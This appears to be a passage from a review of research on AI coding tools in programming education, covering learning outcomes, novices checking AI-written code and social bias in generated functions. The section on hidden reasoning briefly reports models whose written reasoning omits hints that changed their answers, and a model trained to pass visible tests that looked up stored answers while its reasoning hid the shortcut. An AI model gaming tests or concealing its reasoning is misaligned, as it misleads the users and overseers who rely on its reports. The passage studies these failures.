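One of the seven studies, an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that novices can use a code generator without learning less. The participants were children aged 10 to 17 who had never programmed in a text-based language. Over three weeks they attended ten sessions on Python, from variables to loops and lists. The researchers paired the children by their scores on a first test and randomly gave one child in each pair access to Codex. After some dropped out, 69 children completed the course, 33 with Codex and 36 without it.

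In each of the 45 tasks, the children first wrote a program, some of them with Codex, and then all modified a working program without it. The Codex group scored 80% on the writing part, against 44% for the other group, and took much less time. On the modifications, the Codex group scored 66% against 58%, a difference that chance could explain.

The two tests afterwards allowed neither Codex nor the course's documentation:

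| Test | With Codex earlier | Without Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs, one day later | 61% | 63% |
| Modifying programs, one day later | 60% | 59% |
| Writing programs, one week later | 59% | 50% |
| Modifying programs, one week later | 48% | 35% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The children who had used Codex did make more errors while writing programs a week later, but this could be because they skipped fewer tasks. The higher scores a week later came mainly from children who had done well on the first test, which raises a question about fairness more than about harm to students on average.

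However, with only 69 children, the study could have missed a loss of up to about half a standard deviation. The estimated effect on the next day's writing test was −0.05, but the data are compatible with effects from about −0.5 to 0.4.

The course also kept the children from leaving all the work to Codex. After each program that Codex wrote, they had to modify a working program themselves. People rather than an automatic checker reviewed their submissions and explained what was wrong. The researchers suggest that Codex turned the task of creating a program into one of using and modifying it, a sequence already common in introductory courses. A student using ChatGPT at home to meet a deadline has no such second task, so the experiment is stronger evidence for using a code generator in this kind of course than for unrestricted use.

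### Two C assignments with contradictory results

Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver (2025), in *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming*, studied 27 students taking a first course in C. They used a crossover design, so each group did one assignment with ChatGPT and one without it. One group had ChatGPT for an assignment on functions, and the other had it for an assignment on structures, which bundle related data such as a book's title, author and price. After each assignment, the students answered five questions about its concepts.

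The functions assignment took about 8 minutes with ChatGPT and 40 without it, and the structures assignment took about 14 minutes with it and 32 without. Overall scores on the concept questions did not differ significantly for functions, but for structures they were higher in the ChatGPT group.

The experiment is weak evidence about learning because the report contradicts itself. The abstract says that ChatGPT users had lower conceptual scores on functions, but the report's counts give them 40 correct answers and the other group 34. One count lists 14 correct answers from a group of 13 students. For structures, the text says that the ChatGPT group wrote better code, but the other group has better printed averages for correctness, code quality, compiler warnings and error handling.

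Another design problem is that students chose their own groups by enrolling in a section of the course. A crossover can cancel out a lasting difference between such groups, but only if the researchers combine the results from both assignments. Andleeb and colleagues analyzed each assignment separately, so a difference in ability between the sections could still look like an effect of ChatGPT.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

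Shen and Tamkin published their experiment in January 2026, after Maier and colleagues finished their search. They worked with Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, so the result went against the company's commercial interest. Their 52 participants already knew Python, and more than half had programmed for at least seven years. They were beginners only with Trio, a library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while waiting for something such as a server's reply.

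The study randomly assigned 26 people to each of two groups. Both groups had instructions, short explanations of the concepts and web search, and one also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

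According to Anthropic's summary, the group with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size of 0.738 would put the average person in the AI group at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. With so few participants, the true effect size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their requests.

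The gap was widest on debugging questions, and Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant had to deal with more errors. Programmers have to write `await` before a call to one of Trio's waiting functions. Without it, Python prints a warning and doesn't run the function. Someone who gets this warning has to find out what `await` does, and the quiz tested that kind of knowledge. Someone whose assistant wrote `await` in the right place might never have noticed it.

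The researchers also sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Pattern of use | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
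| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people with the three better patterns averaged about 69%, and the twelve with the three worse patterns about 33%. Participants were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not, but those who had it chose how to use it, so asking for explanations may not have caused the higher scores. People who understood the material may have found it easier to ask good questions, and people who were lost may have kept asking the assistant to fix their code. The groups are also very small, and Anthropic says this analysis does not establish a causal link.

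Even taken at face value, the table is only modestly encouraging. People who used the assistant well avoided the loss, but they scored about the same as people who had no assistant, so there is little sign that they learned more. Those who typed out the assistant's code by hand got about the same quiz scores as those who pasted it, so a rule against copy and paste would probably not help much.

The experiment may overstate the harm AI would do in an ordinary course, because the researchers told participants to work as fast as possible and paid them a fixed fee. A student with an exam in a month has more reason to slow down. On the other hand, participants used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect a coding agent, which requires even less from the user, to do more harm.

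### Recall two days later

Bergh and Vassar studied beginners, most of them in or just past their first programming course at a single university. They analyzed 55 of 59 students, 29 with ChatGPT and 26 who could use Google with its AI features turned off. The students had 30 minutes to complete three C functions. They then answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later. Three markers scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in.

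| Measure | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code that students felt was their own | 45% | 81% |

The students with ChatGPT handed in better programs than those without AI but remembered less about them. The effect size for recall was 0.71 at first and 0.77 two days later, which would put the average ChatGPT user at roughly the 22nd to 24th percentile of the group without AI. Immediately after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately reproduce a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the group without AI.

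Recall fell by only one or two percentage points in each group over the two days, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot. ChatGPT users had therefore learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster, so a revision session two days later could not have preserved the knowledge they lacked.

One likely reason ChatGPT users had lower recall scores is that they spent less time on the tasks. They averaged 16 minutes, compared with 24 for students without AI. On the last and hardest exercise, they averaged 6 minutes, compared with 11. Bergh and Vassar did not adjust the recall scores for time, which was the right choice because ChatGPT caused the difference in time, so adjusting for it would have removed part of ChatGPT's effect. Without that adjustment, however, the experiment does not show whether ChatGPT users would have caught up if they had spent the eight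 minutes they saved reading the code.

The test measured memory of these tasks more than general programming skill. Some questions covered general concepts, but others asked about special cases and details of the student's own solution, and none required writing a new program. A student may forget a line of code and still be able to write an equivalent one, just as most experienced programmers could not recite code they wrote recently. Poor recall suggests that students paid little attention, but it does not establish that they would fail an exam.

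The figures for ownership need similar care, because students who had ChatGPT write the code were being accurate if they said it wasn't theirs. Answers also varied widely within the ChatGPT group, as expected when about half of the students wrote code themselves.

A chat assistant can be a poor tutor even for a student determined to learn. One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor by asking for hints instead of solutions, but the conversation kept returning to the same points and the student ran out of time on the second exercise. The averages don't include this student because the analysis left out anyone who did not attempt the third exercise.

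### Why single sessions look worse than whole courses

The losses in these two experiments, each about three quarters of a standard deviation, are far larger than the average of −0.06 in the studies that barred AI from the test. The most likely explanation is what happens between the exercise and the test. Shen and Tamkin tested people within minutes, and Bergh and Vassar's students had no particular reason to revise in the 48 hours before their test. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis took place in courses, where students also attend classes, do other exercises and prepare for the exam. Someone who learned little from Monday's homework can make up for it later, but the exam score doesn't show how much extra study that took.

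If this is right, the single-session experiments measure what a student loses on one exercise, and the course studies measure how much of that loss remains after everything else the student does. In a course where students delegate every exercise and never revise, the results would be closer to those of the single sessions. There is some evidence of this from school mathematics. In a trial that Trattner summarizes, unrestricted AI raised students' practice scores but lowered their later scores without it.

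The explanation is still a guess, because no study here followed the same students from single exercises to a final exam. The experiments also differ in their tools, participants and tests.

### The objection that the tests are out of date

Programmers now work with AI every day, so a test without it may seem to measure a skill students will never need. On this view, the 0.76 from tests that allowed AI is the figure that matters.

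One difficulty with this view is that coding agents can now complete an entire first-course assignment. If the test allows them, almost everyone can get nearly full marks, and a teacher would learn nothing from the scores about what each student contributes.

Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz with the future of programming in mind, so they left out code writing, where an AI tool or a web search can easily fix syntax mistakes. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to check AI-written code. The objection therefore has little force against their result. It has more force against the finding that students cannot recall a line of C, and some against Kazemitabaar and colleagues' tests of writing small programs by hand.

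Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computing students, most of them postgraduates, build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. They randomly gave some students an agent that edited their files, and the others a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of AI help, not AI help with none.

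The agent users finished faster and built more accurate websites, but they then did much worse on questions about their own code, with an effect size above 0.8. The questions covered, for example, which functions the code contained, what a snippet was for and how changing a particular line would affect the website. Someone who has to approve an agent's work needs to be able to predict the effect of such a change, but this was the only type of question on which the agent users were not clearly worse.

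Next, all the students extended their own websites with help only from the restricted chatbot. They had to add another way to win, color the players' symbols and add a reset button. The agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started from more complete code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, the chatbot users did better. This adjustment needs caution because almost everyone did well with the agent. An agent user with a poor first version may therefore have been a weaker student than a chatbot user with an equally poor one.

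Among the agent users, scores on an earlier quiz about web programming predicted how well people understood their first website, but not how accurate it was. A marker who saw only the websites would have missed this difference in understanding. This is the best available reply to the objection, because it suggests that knowledge acquired without an agent helps people understand what an agent produces.

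The reply assumes that people will have to understand and check AI-written code for years to come, but agents are getting better at finding their own mistakes. If they become reliable enough, programmers may no longer need to debug, just as they no longer need to translate programs into machine code by hand. The objection is therefore a disagreement about the future of programming work, which a quiz given either an hour or two days after an exercise cannot resolve. None of these experiments followed students into jobs where they supervise agents.

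## What the tools do not show about how they reached an answer

Professionals supervising an agent and novices doing homework both have to approve AI-written code. They can read the code and usually an explanation of it, but neither fully shows how the tool arrived at the program. Students cannot see or check this hidden reasoning, which involves four separate problems: missing steps, explanations that do not describe what the model did, unknown sources, and changes that the vendor makes to the model. A teacher's worked solution has some of these problems too.

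### Four gaps, compared with a teacher's solution

When a student asks a chat assistant for a function, it usually gives them the finished version. The student cannot see why it uses two loops, or what is wrong with the single loop they would have tried. A teacher who puts a polished solution on a slide leaves out the same things. In both cases the student can ask for the steps, but only after realising that some are missing.

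An explanation can also be correct without describing what the model did. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the calculations inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One set estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Teachers may do something similar, since experts do much of their work by habit and give a neater explanation afterwards.

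A mismatch between the steps a model describes and the way it reached its answer does not harm a child learning to add, because carrying the 1 is a sound method. It matters when a student treats the explanation as evidence that the answer is right. If the model did not follow the steps it described, those steps can be sound and the answer still wrong.

Most commercial vendors publish little about the text and code they use for training, so a student cannot tell whether a line of code reflects current practice or a ten-year-old forum post. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the OLMo models as fully open, with public training data, code and weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output). But public training data does not by itself show which examples shaped a particular answer. A teacher can usually name the textbook behind an exercise, though not the origin of every programming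 habit.

Vendors also replace and adjust their models, so a lecturer who tests a tool in August may find it behaves differently in October. Codex, for example, was unavailable by 2023. Even an unchanged model can give two students different programs for the same request, as Codex did with the longest-word exercise. A worked solution on a course website changes only when a teacher edits it, and the teacher knows what changed.

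Teachers also make mistakes, but *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) points out that teaching staff can recheck their own statements and ask the course instructor for help, which the AI assistants it examined could not do. This contrast is weaker for coding agents, because they test and correct their own programs. However, these corrections are further steps that students don't see unless they read the log.

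### A faulty function with a plausible explanation

Suppose an exercise asks for the average of all marks of 50 or higher, or `None` if there are no such marks. A chat assistant might return this function:

```python
def average_passing(marks):
    if not marks:
        return None
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for mark in marks:
        if mark >= 50:
            total += mark
            count += 1
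    return total / count
```

The explanation underneath might be that the function returns `None` for an empty list to avoid dividing by zero, and otherwise adds up the passing marks and divides the total by their count.

The function correctly returns 70.0 for `[40, 60, 80]` and `None` for an empty list, but it crashes for `[30, 45]`. This list passes the check at the top because it is not empty, but no mark reaches 50, so `count` stays at 0 and the last line divides by zero. The function should check `count` after the loop instead of the list before it. Codex often failed a similar exercise in 2021.

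To find this fault by reading the code, a novice has to think of a class in which everybody failed. They also have to know that `if not marks` catches only an empty list, see that the loop never increases `count` for such a class, and know that Python stops with an error when a program divides by zero. The explanation makes a novice less likely to think of such a class, because it mentions the danger of dividing by zero and gives the impression that the function has dealt with it.

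*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an evaluation of AI feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes errors that students soon notice from convincing but wrong explanations that go unnoticed. A student who wrote "0.30€" and is corrected to "30 cents" will realise that the original answer was right, but one who reads a fluent, incorrect account of a statistical concept may learn it. In the averaging function, the crash is easy to notice once it happens, while the misleading explanation is not. One programming student quoted in *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025) worried that students who ask without thinking first "might absorb wrong information without noticing".

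### Looking for the fault in the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often leaves out things that determined the answer. A student who reads it may therefore not find the case that the code fails to handle. Young tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The final answers, which are all that many students read, mentioned hints much less often.

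Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar gaps with ordinary questions, although models trained to reason at length had fewer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an omission does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. Students can therefore still learn from written reasoning, though it may be incomplete.

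The code may also lack something that the reasoning mentions. *Decalage* (2026) examined functions written by small language models that were told to write secure code. An automatic text search found a check in only about half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned one, and in 17% of the others. The search may have missed checks written in unusual ways, and larger models may do better. The reasoning was somewhat informative, but a student who wants to know whether a function handles an empty list still has to read the function.

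### Beginners reading AI code

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested whether beginners can read AI code well enough to do this. Their 32 participants at Northeastern University had completed one programming course. In each of five tasks, they read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read a version of the function written by Code Llama, an older model, and predicted its output for the same inputs. Half of the AI-written functions were wrong, and the researchers warned the students that the code might have bugs.

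One problem was to reverse each word in a list and then sort the results. For `['cat', 'dog', 'ant']`, a correct function returns `['god', 'tac', 'tna']`. One faulty version reversed each word, sorted the results and then reversed each word again, returning `['dog', 'cat', 'ant']`. Someone who assumes the code does what the description asks will predict the wrong list.

Students predicted all three outputs correctly for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the functions, and they did significantly worse when the function was faulty. Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the same output for the description and the code when the code returned something else. Only three said they had assumed the code worked.

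Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, but some students may have relied on the description because they could not read the code. Eighteen students came across Python features they did not know, such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word, and 13 came across unfamiliar library functions. One student thought it was a mistake for a function to call itself, though this is a standard technique called recursion. Code Llama's compact style is normal among professionals, but introductory courses seldom teach it.

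The 32.5% also understates how often students noticed that something was wrong. Half the students reported sometimes thinking a function was faulty without being able to work out what it would return. Such a suspicion may be enough for a student to reject the code, though not to repair it.

A larger experiment measured how often people notice errors, though in statistics rather than programming. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot that made planned factual errors. The 177 participants could check its answers in a textbook or on the web, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those whose chatbot made errors solved 25% to 30% of the practice problems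 correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but such a large gap suggests that many errors went unnoticed.

A follow-up by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that shorter chatbot answers helped people detect errors of logic. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, people accepted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Hedging every answer doesn't help people decide which ones to check, so they may use the chatbot less.

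### What 917 students did with planted bugs

Students in Pădurean and colleagues' experiment could run the code, unlike Zi and colleagues' participants. The Auckland students worked on up to five C exercises, such as counting the negative numbers in an array or finding the position of the last zero. To plant a bug in a correct program, the system prompted the model that had written it, GPT-4o-mini, for five faulty versions. It then gave the student the first one that compiled but failed hidden tests. One faulty program counted every negative number twice, another returned the position after the last zero, and a third started a binary addition with a 1 already carried.

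The tests flagged every faulty program and the instructions had warned of mistakes, so the experiment shows what students did once they knew a program was wrong, but not how many would have noticed these bugs on their own. The table covers cases where the first program a student received for an exercise was faulty.

| What students did | After a planted bug | After a failure of the student's own request |
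|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
| Sent a new request first | 31% | 52% |
| Got the program working, among those who edited first | 92% | 63% |
| Typical (median) size of the edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

A program with a planted bug usually needed only one small change to be correct, while the other failures often came from a request that described the exercise wrongly or incompletely. The higher success rate after planted bugs therefore does not mean that students read those programs better.

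Success after a new request is even weaker evidence that the student understood anything. Pădurean and colleagues counted a request as successful if the model's next program was correct before the system planted another bug in it. Requests made after a planted bug succeeded 88% of the time. But the model had just solved the exercise, so it could probably solve it again regardless of what the student understood.

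The edits are better evidence of skill. Most students who tried to repair a nearly correct program managed it, in one or two runs on average. Their success rate was far higher than the 32.5% in Zi and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks were very different. The Auckland students saw which test had failed, could try again as often as they liked, and had to find one small fault rather than predict three exact outputs. Students who expected to fail at editing could also send a new request, and they are not counted in the 92%.

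The failed tests probably helped students most. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (2026) reports that some students recovered from wrong AI code by studying the failed tests and error messages and by tracing the code's variables step by step. Even with this help, only about half of the Auckland students agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and about two thirds said they understood their own code better than AI code. The experiment had no comparison group or later test, so it is unclear whether the practice made anyone better at checking.

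### What a test can reveal

A student can run an AI-written function and compare the result with the right one without knowing how the model produced the code. An AI-written essay on gene editing is harder to check, because the student has to look elsewhere to find out whether its claims are true. One could argue that hidden reasoning therefore hardly matters for code, since the student can observe what the program does.

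This reply is strong when a course supplies good tests. An automatic checker that includes a list of failing marks will expose the fault in the averaging function immediately, however convincing the explanation is. The student then knows the program is wrong and has an input on which it fails.

A passing test is weaker evidence, because it covers only the inputs someone chose. This function returns the right results for `[40, 60, 80]` and for an empty list:

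```python
def average_passing(marks):
    if marks == [40, 60, 80]:
        return 70.0
    return None
```

A program can pass a test by returning a stored answer instead of computing it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes experiments that rewarded a small model for passing tests it could see. Many of its solutions looked up the expected answers in a table and then failed hidden tests. After ordinary training of this kind, the model's written reasoning often contained only general remarks about debugging and did not mention the table. A student is unlikely to meet such a crude shortcut in homework, but more ordinary faults can go unnoticed in the same way if no test covers them.

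A faulty program can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. One of the planted bugs in Auckland was a counter that the program never set to 0. In C, such a counter may start at any number, including 0, so the program may give a correct result by chance.

When no automatic checker supplies test inputs, students have to choose their own, and they seldom choose unusual ones. Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, watched 19 students build a budgeting website with Replit, a tool that writes the code and hides it by default. The students tried an edge case, such as a negative amount or an empty field, in only 26 of their 1,164 interactions with the website itself. None of them wrote a unit test, which is code that automatically checks one small part of a program.

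Only four of the nine students from a first programming course tried any edge cases, even though their course taught this kind of testing. Six of ten students from an advanced course tried them. Geng and colleagues suggest that many students never got to edge cases because basic features kept failing. A better tool would give students more time for edge cases, but they would also have less reason to look for problems in a website that works on ordinary inputs.

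A failed test also does not show why the code failed. Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, gave 37 beginners a Java exercise that their version of ChatGPT could not solve directly. Students had to find a method that handled a missing value badly and write code that triggered the resulting error. Of the 23 who used the chatbot, many submitted its wrong code, pasted the error message back and asked for a fix, which was often wrong too. The test correctly detected the wrong code each time, but they passed the result to the chatbot instead of using it to understand the code. A current model would probably solve this exercise at once, so the same cycle is now more likely in larger projects.

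### Why checking takes some of the skill a course teaches

Checking the averaging function requires much of the knowledge needed to write it. The students who most need the tool's help are therefore often the least able to follow the common advice to use AI but verify the output.

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who make software by describing it to an AI tool, divided equally among professionals, novices and people without programming training. The groups had similar opinions of the quality and weaknesses of AI code. But people with less experience had more trouble understanding the code when errors arose, and relied more on asking the tool again. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI code before using it, and only the group without training included people who said they never do. These are self-reports, but they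 suggest that warning students about mistakes in AI code will not be enough.

The statistics learners in Li and colleagues' study had the same difficulty. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner with little or mistaken knowledge may see no conflict.

The evidence from programming is less clear. In the experiment by Pitts and colleagues, students who rated their programming knowledge higher made better decisions overall about the chatbot's advice (correlation 0.37). This was apparently because they rejected good advice less often, not because they spotted more of the bad advice. The experiment was small and could easily have missed a link between knowledge and spotting bad advice, but it does not support the idea that a little more programming knowledge reliably protects students from errors.

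Testing partly helps, because a student can judge a program's output without understanding every line. In 55 of the 160 tasks in Zi and colleagues' experiment, students worked out all three correct outputs from the description but failed to predict what the code would return. If they could have run the faulty functions, they could have compared the results with their own correct predictions. They would still have needed an input that exposed the fault and the skill to repair it. In another 65 tasks, students got at least one output wrong from the description, so a test based on that output could have led them to reject a correct program or accept a faulty one.

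## Bias in the code the tools write

A program can pass every test a teacher has written and still treat people unfairly. Bias here means a systematic tendency in a tool's output that the task does not justify. Social bias in a program's logic harms the people the program assesses, for example when a function gives younger applicants extra points. Help that varies with who the student appears to be is a separate question, because it harms the student. Technical defaults are tendencies such as using a popular library, or a paid service from the tool's own vendor, when the task does not call for it. They can reduce the student's practice or cost them money, but they do not discriminate against anyone.

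### An age rule in a scholarship function

Suppose a student asks a chat assistant for a function that scores scholarship applicants so that they can be ranked. The student pastes in the available fields, which are grade average, household income, age and gender. The assistant might return this:

```python
def scholarship_score(applicant):
    score = 0
    if applicant["grade_average"] >= 85:
        score += 2
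    if applicant["household_income"] < 30000:
        score += 2
    if applicant["age"] < 25:
        score += 1
    return score
```

The student never asked for an age rule. The function runs without errors and the ranking looks sensible, so nothing draws attention to it. To detect the rule, the student can create two applicants who differ only in age:

```python
younger = {"grade_average": 90, "household_income": 20000,
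           "age": 22, "gender": "female"}
older = {**younger, "age": 41}
print(scholarship_score(younger), scholarship_score(older))
```

The second statement copies the first applicant and changes the age to 41. The program prints `5 4`. The applicants differ only in age, so age caused the one-point drop. If the student changes the gender instead, both applicants score 5.

A protected attribute is a personal trait, such as age or gender, that should not affect a program's decision. The program is biased if changing only a protected attribute would change its decision for some person. In symbols, *f(n, p)* ≠ *f(n, p′)*, where *f* is the program, *n* is everything else about the person, and *p* and *p′* are two values of the protected attribute.

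This test works even though nobody knows the correct score. But someone has to decide which attributes are protected for the task, since an age limit would be right for a youth award. The test also misses indirect discrimination. A rule that deducts a point for a gap in education may disadvantage parents without mentioning gender or family.

### The Code Bias Score and its first use

The Code Bias Score is the percentage of generated programs that contain at least one rule that treats people unequally based on a protected attribute. If a tool writes 100 scholarship functions and 30 of them contain such a rule, its score is 30%. The score does not measure how much the rules matter, so a rule that gives younger applicants one extra point counts the same as a rule that rejects everyone over 25.

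*Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the score and reported 82.64% for Codex. The prompts contained two finished functions, one for selecting bad cars and one for selecting delicious apples, followed by the first line of a third, such as `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`, for the model to complete. A classifier trained on programs labelled by people was used to identify which results were biased.

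These prompts encouraged biased code, because both finished functions select items by comparing a field with a fixed value, such as the color red, and a model that continues the pattern has to name an ethnicity. Codex scored almost the same with randomly chosen positive adjectives (82.38%) as with negative ones (81.90%), which suggests that the form of the prompt mattered more than its hostility. Larger models generally scored higher. Liu and colleagues concluded that larger models learn more social bias, but the scores may also be higher because larger models are better at continuing a pattern.

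The 82.64% figure therefore measures how often Codex completed a prejudiced function that someone else had begun. Students rarely give it such functions to complete. Liu and colleagues noted that a standard set of programming problems, which resemble first-course exercises, contained almost nothing about people.

### Rates with neutral requests

*Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi and colleagues, 2024) introduced 343 more realistic tasks with neutral wording, 51 of them about university admissions and awards. Its system, Solar, automatically generates paired tests like the one above. In each task, the model receives a description of a person with relevant attributes, such as field of study, and sensitive ones, such as gender and religion. It must then complete a function such as `suitable_for_journalist`. One program written by GPT-3.5 rejected anyone who was transgender.

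Each model wrote five programs per task, or 1,715 in total. The table gives the share of programs with any biased rule and the shares with a biased rule for each of four of the seven attributes tested.

| Model | Any attribute | Age | Gender | Race | Employment status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6% | 31.3% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 33.2% |
| Codechat-bison (Google) | 40.1% | 21.8% | 14.7% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
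| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% | 14.7% | 5.3% | 4.3% | 22.7% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.3% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% | 17.5% |

When the models used race, the groups they selected most often differed: Black people for GPT-3.5, white people for Google's model, Asian people for CodeLlama, and Hispanic and Asian people for Claude 3 Haiku.

These rates still overestimate bias in ordinary coursework, because every task included sensitive attributes. A student who designs a program to award scholarships may never include a field for religion, in which case the code can't use religion to choose recipients.

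*FairCoder* has a similar limitation. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write functions that score job candidates, college applicants and patients. Each prompt gave an example function that adds or subtracts points for each attribute, then asked for a similar function whose attributes included sensitive ones. A model that simply follows the example will produce a biased rule.

All 11 models wrote code that gave college applicants more points if their parents had advanced degrees. Most also favored applicants from high-income families, although GPT-4o was more balanced. Most also favored younger candidates in hiring code. Bias was weaker for gender and race, which earlier research had studied more. A student who checks a scholarship function only for gender and race bias could miss the most likely problem, a rule that favors applicants with educated parents.

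Some rules are harder to judge, such as when GPT models wrote code that sometimes gave women extra points for jobs dominated by men, with the explanation that this promotes diversity. A paired test detects such a rule, but whether the rule is unfair is a policy question. The student should at least know that the program contains it.

Du and colleagues also asked the models to invent test cases, which were more biased than the functions. For a function that estimates HIV risk, every model made the high-risk cases mostly male, and most models also made them Black. Students often need made-up people to test a program, so this bias could enter a project even if its logic is fair.

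*FairCoder* reports a fairness score instead of the Code Bias Score, and the two are easy to misread when compared. The fairness score is *R + E − RE*, where *R* is the share of answers that leave out the sensitive attribute and *E* measures, from 0 to 1, how evenly the remaining answers treat the groups. For example, an *R* of 0.8 and an *E* of 0.3 would give 0.86, which is also GPT-4o's score for functions. A model can therefore score well even if it strongly favors one group whenever it uses the attribute.

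### Data projects

Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, studied the task closest to a student's data project. They asked GPT-4o to write functions that predict credit risk, income or reoffending from the columns of three public datasets. They generated 100 functions for each combination of dataset and prompt, and called a function biased if changing the protected attribute changed its result for more than 10% of people.

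The wording of the request made a large difference. When GPT-4o had to use every column of the credit data, 62% of the functions it wrote were biased by sex, compared with 21% when it could choose the essential columns. A student who pastes in all the column names and asks for a function that uses them is therefore more likely to get a biased one.

Letting the model choose did not prevent bias with the income data, where 78% of functions were biased by sex, 93% by marital status and 99% by age, but none by race. Gemini's results were similar. The task partly explains these high rates. If men in the data earn more on average, a rule based on sex can make the predictions more accurate. The rule becomes discriminatory when, for example, a lender uses the predictions to decide on loans. A student marked only on accuracy has no reason to remove the rule.

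### Which remedies worked

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, May 2026) extends the Solar research. Its headline rates are the same as in 2024, for the same four models, so they are not evidence about newer tools. The new material is mostly about remedies. The table combines both papers' results for GPT-3.5.

| Remedy | Code Bias Score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to think step by step and ensure fairness | 60.6% | 72.7% |
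| Also tell it that it is a fair and impartial developer | 60.6% | 68.7% |
| Tell it which attributes failed Solar's tests, for three rounds | 60.6% | 8.8% |
| Divide the work among agents that plan, design, write and test | 36.0% | 24.5% |
| Add agents that look for bias and remove it, for three rounds | 48.4% | 16.9% |

The starting rates differ because the experiments gave GPT-3.5 different instructions and roles. Rabbi and colleagues compare the 24.5% rate for divided work with the original 60.6%, which exaggerates the benefit of dividing the work. The fairer baseline is 36.0%, the rate for a single developer agent in the same system.

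General requests for fairness were also unreliable with other models. The step-by-step request raised the score of Google's model from 40.1% to 55.5%. It made almost no difference to Claude 3 Haiku's score, which rose to 48.8% when the prompt also told the model to act as a fair developer. CodeLlama improved slightly. When Rabbi and colleagues told every agent in the divided system to consider fairness, the score rose from 24.5% to 31.1%. They suggest that no agent acted because responsibility was shared, but each figure comes from only about 290 working programs, so the rise could be due to chance.

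In the last remedy in the table, the Fairness Monitor Agent, one agent lists the attributes the task needs and forbids all others before any code is written. After another agent writes the program, a reviewer looks for rules that use a forbidden attribute, and a repairer rewrites the function without those rules. The programs made better use of the relevant attributes afterwards. Most of the remaining bias involved employment status, which the reviewer tended to accept as relevant because it is related to income.

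Chen and colleagues found an even simpler remedy, which was to tell GPT-4o which attribute was protected before it chose the columns. The measured bias then fell to zero on all three datasets. Step-by-step reasoning also worked in their tests, reducing bias by sex in the income functions from 78% to 5%. Their prompt asked the model which attributes the task needed and which it should avoid, whereas Rabbi and colleagues asked only for careful thought and fairness. GPT-4o is also more capable than GPT-3.5, so the wording may not explain the whole difference in results.

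The remedies that worked best either told the model which attributes to leave out or had it select them. A student can do the same by asking for a ranking based only on grades and household income.

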